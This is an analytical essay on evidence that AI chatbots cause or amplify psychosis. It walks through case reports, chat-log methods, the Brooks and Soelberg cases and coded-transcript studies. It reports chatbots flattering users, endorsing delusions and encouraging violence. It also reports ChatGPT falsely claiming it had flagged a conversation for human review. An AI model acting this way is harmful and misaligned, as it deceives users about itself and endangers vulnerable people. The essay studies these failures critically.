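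Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to take a "technological history" that covers night-time chatbot use, lost sleep and what happened when the patient stopped. This would help identify the cause of the delusions only if the psychiatrist also asks when the poor sleep began.

Joseph Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that Ms. A's idea that she could communicate with her dead brother arose only during the night of chatting. "There was no precursor," he wrote. The logs make this believable for the idea, but her illness did have a possible precursor, the 36-hour shift before the chats. In the same article, Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia, said that it may be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging.

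### "No previous psychiatric history"

A lack of psychiatric history, which press stories and case reports often stress, is hardly evidence that a chatbot caused the psychosis. Everyone who has a first psychotic episode lacks an earlier one, so the probability of finding no earlier psychosis is 100% whether a chatbot caused the episode or it was a coincidence, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A person with no earlier psychosis could be an example of claim 3, that chatbots have made people psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well, but the absence of earlier psychosis gives no reason to think that he is one.

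A history that was also free of anxiety and depression would be slightly stronger evidence against prior illness, because these conditions often precede psychosis. That evidence would also depend on someone having checked for them.

A first episode at an unusual age could be better evidence. The University of Birmingham says that first episodes commonly come between 16 and 30, and four of the seven patients in the detailed case reports were in that range. Of the other three, one had been psychotic before, one had just taken a large quantity of drugs, and one was a 13-year-old whose final diagnosis was bipolar disorder. All three cases are fairly easy to explain without the chatbot. A first episode in a healthy 55-year-old would be more surprising, though psychiatrists do see first episodes at that age. An ordinary age is only weak evidence against claim 3, because if chatbots trigger illness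 in susceptible people, most of those affected will be at the age when susceptible people usually fall ill.

The lack of a family history is weak evidence that a chatbot caused the illness, because most people with schizophrenia have no parent or sibling who has it. Suppose 85% of patients whose illness only coincided with their chatbot use have no affected close relative, compared with 95% of patients whom a chatbot made ill. The likelihood ratio is then 95 divided by 85, or about 1.1.

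Quick recovery after the chats stop is more promising evidence that they caused the psychosis, but some psychoses end quickly whatever the patient does. Nielsen and Osler point to acute and transient psychotic disorder, which starts suddenly, often with no apparent stress beforehand, and clears up within weeks or even days. They hypothesize that many of the people in the press cases had it. A fast recovery would be stronger evidence if the patient stopped the chats but took no medication, slept no better and changed nothing else.

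An imaginary patient with the best of these features would be 55, have no affected relatives, and recover at home within a week after giving up his chatbot and doing nothing else. If the likelihood ratios are 2 for his age, 1.1 for his family history and 3 for his recovery, and the three are independent, the combined ratio is 6.6. If the odds that the chatbot made him ill were first put at 1 to 10, the probability would now be about 40%. None of the seven published patients comes close to this description.

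### Why a vulnerability does not clear the chatbot

A brother's schizophrenia or a patient's past depression does not rule out a chatbot as a contributing cause, though some sceptics treat it as if it does. An allergy, similarly, does not make peanuts harmless to the person who has it. Nielsen and Osler note that even drug-induced psychosis and post-traumatic stress disorder, which are named for a single cause, seem to require some predisposition. Partly for this reason, they dislike the term "AI-induced psychosis" and compare it to "job loss psychosis". Their objection to the name is fair, but losing a job can push a vulnerable person into illness, and a chatbot might too.

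In the earlier invented example, 10 in every 100 students with a family history of schizophrenia became psychotic without chatbots and 12 in every 100 with them. A doctor reading the files of those twelve would find the family history in every one, although two of the twelve would not have become psychotic without a chatbot. If chatbots never make anyone without such a history psychotic, those two illnesses each needed both the vulnerability and the chatbot, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage was due to each.

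Claim 3 therefore includes vulnerable people who would otherwise have stayed well, but not people who were already psychotic. Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues raised a narrower question in a passage of their 2025 preprint that Nielsen and Osler quote. They called it an open question whether chatbots can bring on "a persistent state of psychosis" in somebody with no history and "without excessive risk factors". Even if chatbots can't do this, claim 3 could still be true of people with many risk factors.

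Several researchers have proposed such joint explanations. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's flattery and false statements, and Hudon and Stip describe chatbots as "contextual modifiers" that act on existing vulnerability. These explanations are plausible, but they can fit almost any patient, because a patient with no known vulnerability may have an unknown one. They become testable when they predict how much more often vulnerable people fall ill with heavy chatbot use than without it.

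Sleep loss is harder to classify than an inherited vulnerability because it can be an alternative explanation for the delusions or the means by which chatbot use contributes to them. Torous cautions that even where AI looks like the catalyst, people have often been overusing it, staying up all night and isolating themselves, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. But if someone stays up because they can't stop chatting, the lost sleep is part of the chatbot's effect. Ms. A lost sleep in both ways, as she was awake the first night for a hospital shift and stayed up on a later night using ChatGPT.

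If lost sleep causes most of the harm, an absorbing video game might harm the same person in a similar way. Making the chatbot less flattering would then help only to the extent that it got people to bed earlier. That would count against claim 5, that training models to please causes the harm.

Drugs are usually a more straightforward competing explanation. The London patient took mushrooms and ketamine before his long conversations with ChatGPT about enlightenment, so those conversations did not lead him to take them. But a chatbot can also influence drug use. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which lists reported cases alongside each person's known vulnerabilities, says that the chatbot advised the man with the simulation delusion to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine. If he followed this advice, the chatbot contributed to any effects of the additional ketamine. The advice to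 take *more* also suggests that he was already taking some, and ketamine can cause strange experiences by itself.

### From the influencing machine to the internet

Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. In 1810 the English apothecary John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was controlling him with an "air loom" that worked by magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed their thoughts and bodily sensations on an "influencing machine", which resembled the most advanced equipment of the day but worked mysteriously. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews later evidence. Slovenian hospital records from 1881 to 2000 show more delusions of outside influence and control after radio and television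 arrived, and American records from 1913 to 1999 show a similar rise in delusions about technology. In 1997 doctors described a patient with delusions about the internet.

The most recent large study in their review covers 228 people treated for psychosis at an American outpatient programme between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 with delusions, 104 had delusions about technology, such as hacked phones or coded messages online. The odds of having such a delusion rose by about 15% a year, or roughly threefold over eight years. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 31% a year, so the eight-year rise could be anywhere from negligible to more than eightfold.

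Reports of chatbot-linked delusions can increase without more people becoming ill. For example, a clinic might see 100 deluded patients every year, with none mentioning a chatbot in 2021 and twenty mentioning one in 2025, because people now use and talk about chatbots. A journalist could then report twenty cases of a kind that no doctor had seen five years before, even though the clinic was seeing the same number of patients.

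The historical studies fit this picture but can't confirm it. They covered the themes of delusions only in people who were already patients, so they can't show whether radio or television made anyone psychotic. Psychiatrists mostly assume that neither did. Bokhari and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity in their approach, since any new technological theme can be read as the old illness in a new form.

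Two findings in their review in particular make the 2025 stories harder to rely on. Some patients who had never used the internet nevertheless had delusions about it, so the subject of a delusion is poor evidence of what a person has been doing. In 2011, Israeli psychiatrists described three people with internet-related psychosis who had no psychiatric history and were lonely or recently bereaved. Journalists reported very similar cases involving ChatGPT in 2025. Such reports may accompany every new technology whether or not it does harm, or intense online contact may already have been making a few lonely people ill by 2011.

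### A machine that answers back

Unlike a television, a chatbot responds to what its user says. Torous can convincingly tell a patient that the TV isn't talking to him, but he can't say that about a chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, regard the cases as familiar illness in a new setting, but accept that books and films do not converse and that conversation makes it easier to collude with a delusion. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, Morrin said on a podcast that people used to have delusions *about* technology and now, for the first time, have delusions *with* it.

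*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers some early support from a statistical model of conversations between chatbots and users. Delusional content passed in both directions, and the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain it.

This reply is strong on claim 2. A radio can feature in a patient's delusion, but it can't answer his particular doubts or, as the chatbot "Noah" reportedly did, encourage him to skip his medication. On claim 3, the reply offers only a possible mechanism, because a chatbot could help build an elaborate delusion in someone who would soon have had a simpler one without it.

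Psychiatry has an older example of delusions that spread through conversation, *folie à deux*, in which a person with psychosis passes delusions to someone close who was not psychotic before. Nielsen and Osler think the comparison with chatbots is mostly figurative, because a chatbot is not insane, and they note that the latest diagnostic manuals no longer list the condition separately. Amandeep Jutla's view would weaken the comparison further. He told Live Science that a chatbot has no independent grasp of reality, so using one is "essentially chatting with yourself". Still, if one person can talk another into a delusion, it would be rash to assume that a persuasive chatbot could never do the same.

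### Where the psychiatrists disagree

Torous thinks it is possible but "very rare" for a chatbot to act as a catalyst, and that the other roles are more common. He says psychiatrists are "just not seeing" people come to hospital and report that AI caused their illness. This isn't a good test, because a man who believes ChatGPT has revealed the truth to him will not complain that it made him ill, and the Danish student's doctors did not follow up his mention of ChatGPT. Torous's own clinical experience, in which the expected increase in patients did not occur, is better evidence that such cases are uncommon.

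Søren Dinesen Østergaard gives chatbots the largest role. He agrees with the Danish student that the student would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and he has suggested that chatbots may help bring on and maintain mania. He and Torous can both be right, because an effect may be real but very rare, though they would probably disagree about the student's case.

Ragy Girgis, the Columbia psychiatrist who read exchanges for Futurism, has emphasized amplification. *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, a podcast article he wrote with Jutla, Onwuzulike and others, says in its subtitle that chatbots "Amplify Delusional Thinking". Pierre's claim of a "facilitating or mediating role" covers only Ms. A's first episode.

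A doctor applying Torous's definition of a catalyst would need to know that the patient was unlikely to develop the illness anyway. No blood test or brain scan can yet show this for a particular person, so psychiatrists who agree on every fact in the student's file can still disagree about what made him ill.

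## Reading one transcript: who said what first

The Danish student's psychiatrist settled on a diagnosis only after reading his full chat log. A log records the exact wording and time of each message, so it shows the order in which ideas came up. Few people could remember these details after weeks of constant chatting. A wife may correctly recall that a chatbot called her husband a prophet, but she is unlikely to know whether he had asked it an hour earlier to write like scripture.

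The order in which ideas appear in a transcript narrows down what the chatbot can have done. If a man's first message says that his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot did not give him the idea, though it may have made him surer of it. If the chatbot first mentions the spying, it supplied part of the delusion's content.

### A way to read a chat log

Reading a log for this purpose is slow but not difficult.

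1. Collect every conversation the person had with the chatbot, including those from before the trouble started, and put the messages in order of date.
2. Break the final belief into separate statements. "I have a secret mission" might become "I have made a discovery", "the government wants it" and "only I can use it".
3. Search for the earliest appearance of each statement, trying different wordings. Note who wrote it and what the other had written just before.
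4. Follow the statement forward, and mark each message that made it grander or more certain, or that urged the user to act on it.
5. Find each request for a check, such as "Is this real?", and record how the model answered.

The third step takes judgment. Suppose a woman asks why she keeps seeing 11:11 on clocks, and the chatbot answers that some people regard it as a sign. She asks whether it is a sign for her, and the chatbot replies that she may have a calling. The chatbot mentioned a calling first, but her second question practically suggested it, and her first may have come from a belief she already held. Readers will blame the chatbot if they record only who said it first, or the woman if they count hints. It is safer to record the whole exchange and have a second person classify it independently.

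Chatbots also tend to write much more than their users. If a model writes ten words for every one of the user's, most names and technical terms will appear first in its replies, even when it is only rewording the user's ideas. If a man describes suspicions about his employer and the model titles them "Operation Glasshouse", it has contributed only a name, but it would have contributed much more if it had been the first to mention his employer.

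### Allan Brooks

The best-known long log of 2025 belongs to Allan Brooks, a Canadian who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. *The New York Times* published an analysis of it on 8 August, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then read the log with Brooks's permission and published his own analysis in October.

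Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Futurism, summarising the newspaper's analysis, gives 3,000 pages and 21 days. Over 21 days, 300 hours averages more than 14 hours a day, so either Brooks was hardly sleeping or the total includes hours when the chat was open and he was doing something else. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law also say 21 days and more than 300 hours, but they presumably relied on the same log, so their figures don't independently confirm the others.

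Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) says Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and work. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had also asked it whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked a question about pi, which led to a discussion of mathematics and reality. According to *The New York Times*, he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT praised this as insightful. It was soon telling him he was creating a new framework.

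The table applies the first-mention method to the main parts of what he came to believe.

| Part of the belief | Who stated it first | What ChatGPT did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods are too limited to describe the world | Brooks | Praised the remark |
| Brooks has a new mathematical framework | Apparently ChatGPT | Reassured him more than fifty times that it was real |
| He has found critical weaknesses in the internet | Unclear | Urged him to contact the US National Security Agency |
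| A national security agency is watching him | Unclear | Convinced him of it, according to his lawsuit |
| ChatGPT has reported itself to OpenAI | ChatGPT, after Brooks asked for a report | Invented warning flags and a human review |

The first two rows matter most. Brooks's remark about dimensions was vague, but plenty of healthy people find modern physics unsatisfying and say so. ChatGPT apparently recast the remark as a discovery of his own. His log is therefore evidence against the view that users always bring the delusion and the chatbot only agrees with it.

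It is harder to say who started some of the later ideas. Adler writes that ChatGPT "built up" the beliefs that the world's fate was in Brooks's hands and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. Brooks told OpenAI's support staff that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. But ChatGPT could have built up or encouraged these ideas even if Brooks mentioned them first. Searching the log for "tractor beam" would settle who brought that one up. The Logic reports that the claim about surveillance by "at least one national security agency" comes from Brooks's lawsuit, and his lawyers have an interest in presenting ChatGPT as the instigator.

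The origin of the last belief in the table is much clearer, because Adler quotes the messages in a post that *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces in part. After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he wrote that somebody needed to tell OpenAI at once. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Brooks wrote, "Prove to me you're self reporting." ChatGPT answered that his words of distress had automatically triggered a "critical" moderation flag. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it claimed that the session had produced several such flags and was awaiting human review.

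None of this was true, since ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer. Brooks first suggested a report, and ChatGPT then claimed to have made one. When he asked for proof, it only invented more detail. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability, yet he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added it. So a person can believe a chatbot's false statements about itself without being ill.

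### Brooks's requests for a check

Brooks often asked whether his discovery was real. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues count more than fifty replies in which ChatGPT reassured him, about one for every six hours of conversation. In one request he wrote, "You're not just hyping me up, right". A man who only wanted flattery would have had little reason to keep asking, so the requests are some evidence that he was not deliberately steering the model towards it.

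The wording of that request still makes a reassuring answer more likely. A more neutral check would be to paste the theory into a new conversation and ask what errors it contains. The fifty reassurances also shouldn't count as fifty separate judgments. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that models tend to stay consistent with their own earlier replies, so one early endorsement could explain many of the later ones.

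Brooks came out of his delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. Gemini may have been able to help because it had not spent those weeks agreeing with him. But it also slipped into this kind of conversation when journalists from *The New York Times* tested it, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

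It is unclear whether Brooks's belief was a delusion. Delusions are supposed to be fixed, but he repeatedly asked whether he was wrong and gave up the belief within weeks of adopting it. He may have been deluded for a time and then recovered enough to listen, or he may have been a reasonable man misinformed by a persuasive chatbot. ChatGPT affirmed a grandiose falsehood in either case, but the log is an example of claim 1, that chatbots have affirmed *delusions*, only if he was deluded. A psychiatrist who had examined him during those three weeks could have helped to determine whether he was.

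### Adler's percentages

Adler ran ChatGPT's replies through automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers. More than 85% of the replies showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Landymore presents these as shares of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* says the analysis covered 200 messages. If Adler drew the 200 at random, the 85% is accurate to within about five percentage points. If they came from one part of the log, the percentages for the whole conversation could be quite different.

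The percentages fit the quoted messages, but they would be more informative with a comparison, since ChatGPT may also agree unwaveringly with someone who wants help with a cover letter. Brooks's earlier chats would be a good baseline because they involve the same user and partly the same product. If the classifiers had flagged 80% of ChatGPT's replies about recipes and emails, 85% would be unremarkable. A baseline of 10% would suggest that something had changed in May.

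The classifiers also measure agreement without tracing where ideas came from. They could give the same score to a reply that agrees with Brooks's own theory and one that agrees with a theory ChatGPT gave him the day before. Adler attributes such episodes to a mixture of product design, the model's tendencies, how people use it and the support they receive. His explanation is more cautious than claim 5, that the harm comes from training models to please.

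### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Much less of Stein-Erik Soelberg's log is public. He was a 56-year-old former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, with a history of mental health struggles, according to Hawkinson (2025). In early August 2025 he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Most of what is publicly known about his chats comes from excerpts he had posted on social media.

He presumably posted the excerpts because he thought they proved him right. He would have had little reason to post a reply telling him he was mistaken or should see a doctor, so the absence of such replies is weak evidence that ChatGPT rarely wrote them. The excerpts show that ChatGPT sometimes endorsed paranoid beliefs, which is enough for claim 1. They can't show how the beliefs developed, because no one can trace an idea to its first mention without the earlier messages.

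His mother's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 11 December. The suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His own estate filed a second suit in federal court on 29 December, according to *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, an announcement by its lawyers, Hagens Berman.

In one of the exchanges that the mother's estate describes, ChatGPT suggested that a blinking printer was tracking Soelberg and that his mother was probably conspiring to protect it (Gülen, 2025, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself*). ChatGPT could not see the printer, so Soelberg must have mentioned it, and he probably already thought that the blinking meant something. ChatGPT may still have been the first to say that the printer was tracking him or that his mother was involved, and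 either would have been a serious contribution to his delusions.

The first-mention method matters more for the alleged poisoning. *The Blaze* summarises the suit as alleging that ChatGPT "convinced" Soelberg that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. But in an exchange that *The Wall Street Journal* quoted in August, Soelberg made the accusation himself, and ChatGPT replied that it believed him. That was a terrible response, and it may have made him more certain and more dangerous. But someone who read only the summary would think the accusation began with ChatGPT.

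The lawsuits have not produced a complete log. OpenAI has reportedly declined to give the plaintiffs one, so their lawyers have had to quote largely from what Soelberg chose to post. The Blaze also reports that the public logs contain no sign that he was planning the deaths. This is weak evidence that he never discussed such a plan with ChatGPT, because he probably would not have posted it.

### Edited prompts and regenerated replies

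When a ChatGPT user edits an earlier message or regenerates a reply, the conversation branches. The chat continues from the new version and hides the old one, along with everything that followed it. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, a user reported on OpenAI's forum that editing one early prompt had hidden more than 300 later messages, although they still appeared in search results.

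Branches can make the user's choices look like the model's initiative. Suppose a model tells a man he is "chosen" in one reply out of ten, and he regenerates each reply until it does, then carries on from that version. Each round will take ten attempts on average, so after five rounds he will have seen about fifty replies and kept five. A reader of the branch he kept will find the model calling him chosen five times in a row, which had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening without his selection. The man may not think of this as steering, because he saw the other 45 replies as mistakes.

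There is no public evidence that Brooks or Soelberg did this. But a log's page count can't rule it out, because a readable copy may contain only the branch the user kept. A shared ChatGPT page also shows one continuous conversation.

A full account export appears to preserve the other branches. *ChatGPT Export Format*, a guide for programmers, describes each exported conversation as a branching structure with a marker at the end of the active branch. The sample code in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* starts at that marker and works back to the first message, so its output leaves out branches that are still in the file. Another tool, *Stream, analyze, and export ChatGPT conversations to Markdown, text, or JSON*, also follows only the active branch in its text versions. Two people with the same export could therefore disagree about whether Brooks ever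 rejected a reply if one searched the original file and the other searched the converted text.

These descriptions come from independent programmers. One of their guides, Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, warns that companies may change their export formats without notice. OpenAI confirms in its instructions for university accounts that the download can include conversation files and metadata. To test whether branches survive, an investigator could make a new account, edit and regenerate a few messages, and check the export for the old versions. Portable AI Memory also lists a file of the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could show what kind of reply the person approved of.

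Anyone can alter an exported file on their computer. A user can't rewrite ChatGPT's words on a shared page, because OpenAI hosts it, but the page omits the other branches. OpenAI's records could solve both problems if the company has kept them. Nobody seems to doubt that Brooks's log is genuine, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the exchanges were with "an earlier version of ChatGPT". The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes Brooks's suit among the coordinated cases, and the court could order OpenAI to hand over its copy of the log.

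### What a complete log leaves out

Even a transcript that includes every branch may not contain everything that shaped the model's replies. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to all their chats, and ChatGPT can store memories from one chat for use in another. If a woman mentions in March that she feels destined for something, ChatGPT might store this and bring it up in May, during a conversation about gardening. Someone who read only the May conversation would wrongly say that the model raised the idea first. The forum user with the 300 hidden messages reported that memories based on them still existed, so a discarded branch might also influence later replies.

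An investigator needs the chats and also the custom instructions and stored memories as they were at the time. *Decoding Exported Data* labels one type of message "Custom user info", which suggests that some exports contain at least the instructions. The user may also have deleted chats, and an export from one account cannot rule out the use of a second account or another company's chatbot.

A log includes the events of a person's life only if he writes about them. Futurism reports that Brooks had been through a divorce and had liquidated his recruiting business. That kind of stress could have affected his health whether or not he mentioned it to ChatGPT. A user may spend the hours between messages asleep, lying awake, or searching the web for confirmation.

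His mental state before the first relevant message is the hardest thing to recover. He had no history of mental illness, according to news reports, but he could still have been unwell in the days before he asked about pi. His two years of ordinary chats might help show whether he was. If he had started writing at four in the morning during the week before, or had become unusually talkative and confident, something may already have been wrong. An illness already under way would be less likely if his messages hadn't changed, though people can hide symptoms from a chatbot just as they can from a doctor.

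Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to fill some of these gaps by comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to López González. Karthik Sarma hopes the work will identify signs of a crisis that chatbot companies could look for. It could also show whether the first odd messages usually come before or after the first recorded symptoms.

### From first mention to cause

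An investigator with every branch, instruction and memory might find that the model was the first to state every part of a man's delusion. That would prove that the model contributed the text he built the delusion from, but not that he would have stayed well without a chatbot.

Replaying a chat log through other models can show how their replies would have differed. *DelusionEval* (2026) does this with the conversation histories of 18 users. If a second model's reply to Brooks had called his framework worthless, that would suggest a different product could have treated him better. The replay wouldn't show how he would have answered, or how he would have spent those three weeks without any chatbot.

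A chatbot can still do harm when the user raises a delusion first. Soelberg brought up the poisoning claim himself, but he might have doubted it, or deceived himself less about his mother, if ChatGPT had not said that it believed him. To find out whether the reply made him worse, an investigator would need to know how firmly he held the belief before and after it, and the public excerpts don't contain enough to tell.

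## Studies of many transcripts

A single log can show how one person's belief developed, but not whether other conversations went the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found participants through a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. Where they could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o.

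The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026) covered the results for Futurism in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. The number of messages is large, but the sample of 19 people is small, and three of them supplied 57% of the text. One user's log has 121,415 messages and another's has 125.

Most of the published percentages are averages of the 19 users' individual rates, so the shortest log counts as much as the longest. Pooling all the messages instead changes some results considerably. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9% of their messages when averaged across users, but in about 21% of the pooled messages, because a few heavy users had most of the romantic conversations.

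### How the researchers labelled the messages

The logs held nearly 400,000 messages, too many to read and classify by hand, so Moore and colleagues read samples. They drew up 53 codes for things a message might contain, then cut these to 28. The code for delusional thinking, for example, requires an apparently genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. It excludes jokes, fiction and common beliefs such as astrology and the major religions.

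A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. Most codes counted as a match at a score of 7 or higher, and the rest at 9 or higher. With so little context, Gemini could have scored a line of dialogue as a delusion if the user had set up a science fiction story ten messages earlier.

To check Gemini's labels, the researchers took twenty messages for each code, ten that Gemini had marked and ten at random, which made 560. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

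kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini answered yes for 53% of the messages and the human majority for 34%. If both had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed 49% of the time. They agreed 29 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 51, which gives a kappa of 0.566. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The humans agreed with one another only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a version of kappa for several raters.

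In 116 of its 124 disagreements with the human majority, Gemini wrongly marked a code as present. Among the messages chosen at random, it marked a code as present 49 times, and the humans did so 25 times. The percentages for the full logs are therefore probably too high, at least for some codes.

### What the logs contained

| Type of message | Average share of that party's messages | Gemini agreed with the human majority |
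|---|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 14 of 20 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 15 of 20 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 19 of 20 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 17 of 20 |
| Chatbot gives the user or his ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 11 of 20 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 14 of 20 |

The last three rows are among six codes that Moore and colleagues group as sycophancy. They write in their introduction that more than 80% of chatbot messages had at least one of the six, but elsewhere in the paper they say more than 70%, the figure Harrison Dupré reported.

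These results strongly support claim 1, that chatbots have affirmed delusions. Gemini marked 59,822 chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion. Even if nine in ten of those labels were wrong, nearly 6,000 would be correct. The study doesn't include diagnoses, so some of the users may have held false beliefs that a psychiatrist would not call delusions, but that is hard to believe of all 19. One planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing, and another came to believe he had telepathic contact with it.

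The chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than the users did. This doesn't show that the chatbots were leading the users, because a chatbot's replies are usually longer than the user's messages, and one delusional sentence is enough for a whole message to count as endorsing a delusion.

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Conversations went on over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

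The calculation can't show that romance keeps people chatting. It compares messages that came at the same relative point in their conversations. Halfway through a conversation of 200 messages, 100 remain, and halfway through one of 20, ten remain, so the result shows only that longer conversations contain more romance. Romantic messages may prolong a conversation, or people may turn to romance only after hours of talking. Moore and colleagues accept that either is possible. The calculation also pools users with very different habits. One user's median conversation had 6 messages and another's had 196, so a few romantic users who liked long chats could account for much of the difference.

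Moore and colleagues' most alarming result is that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases, although at one point they give 17%. Both percentages are uncertain. The researchers themselves confirmed the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, but they left Gemini to judge the replies. When they checked ten messages that Gemini had marked as facilitating violence, a majority of the human reviewers agreed about only three. Only two of the 19 users wrote five or more of the violent messages. Whatever the true rate, one of the quoted exchanges is dreadful. A user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he thought had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge.

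### The missing comparison group

A sycophancy rate of over 80% means little without the rate in ordinary long chats for comparison, and the same is true of Adler's percentages for Brooks's log. The six codes include a lot of ordinary politeness. "Great idea" counts as sycophancy, and so can restating what someone has said, which therapists do on purpose.

Suppose someone recruited 19 people who had spent just as long with GPT-4o, writing novels or software, and had stayed well. If the same method marked 78% of the chatbot's messages to them as sycophantic, compared with 80% of its messages to the deluded users, the likelihood ratio for a sycophantic message would be 80 divided by 78, or about 1.03. The chatbot would have treated both groups almost the same, so the 80% figure would not help explain why one group became deluded. If the method marked only 20% of the messages to the healthy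 users, the ratio would be 4, and the deluded users' conversations would clearly have been different. Moore and colleagues' results are compatible with either outcome.

They give no rate for ordinary chats, and nobody else appears to have published one that uses their codes. SycEval's 14.66% is the rate at which models gave up a correct answer under pressure. It can't substitute for the missing rate, because a model can praise someone's idea without giving up a correct answer.

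The logs contain a hint that chatbots are often sycophantic in ordinary conversations too. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in about 29% of their messages, so if more than 80% were sycophantic, at least half were sycophantic without endorsing a delusion. Many of those probably came during delusional conversations. But several of the logs cover more than two years and probably include many requests for help with emails and recipes. The researchers could label the ordinary conversations separately and use them as a baseline, as one could with Allan Brooks's earlier chats.

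Even if chatbots flattered deluded users much more than healthy ones, that would not show that flattery caused the delusions. A user who claims to have solved physics invites more praise than one who is fixing a spreadsheet, so deluded users could receive more flattery because they were already deluded.

Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. That is a sensible way to study delusional conversations, but all 19 users had delusions because the researchers selected users who did. Someone who had chatted for 300 hours, received constant flattery and come away upset but not deluded would have been left out. The 19 logs would look the same even if there were a thousand such people for every deluded user. Those people are needed to test claim 3, that chatbots have made people psychotic who would otherwise have stayed well.

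The researchers acknowledge most of this. They write that their codes describe what happened to their participants, that several also fit harmless conversations, and that the codes can't be used to tell a delusional log from any other. Jared Moore was also careful when he told Harrison Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

### A model of mutual influence

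In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta, Moore and others examined how users and chatbots affected each other in these conversations. They used the same 19 users' logs and the same labels, so their study is a second analysis of the same cases, not independent confirmation. They also appear to have used the same check on the labels, which covered twenty user messages and twenty chatbot messages for the two delusion codes.

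Their model predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion from which earlier messages in the conversation did. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so that adding 0.69 doubles the odds. For an average user, the two equations are:

user's log-odds = −2.98 + 1.25 × (recent chatbot delusions) + 1.01 × (recent user delusions)

chatbot's log-odds = −2.57 + 5.68 × (recent user delusions) + 1.25 × (recent chatbot delusions)

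The first number in each equation is the starting point when nobody has recently written anything delusional. It corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the user and 7% for the chatbot. Each term in brackets is a running total, which the model updates before every message from the party it is predicting:

new total = (old total + new delusional messages) × e^(−λ)

λ (lambda) sets how fast a message's influence fades, and each of the four totals has its own λ. For the chatbot's effect on the user, it is 0.86. If a chatbot endorses a delusion once, the total before the user's next message is e^(−0.86), or about 0.42. Multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.53, which raises the user's odds of writing something delusional by a factor of 1.7, taking the probability from about 5% to 8%.

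The same arithmetic gives the effect of one isolated delusional message in each direction. The numbers are how many times higher the odds become.

| Delusional message from | Raises the odds of one from | Next turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Chatbot | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot | User | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 |
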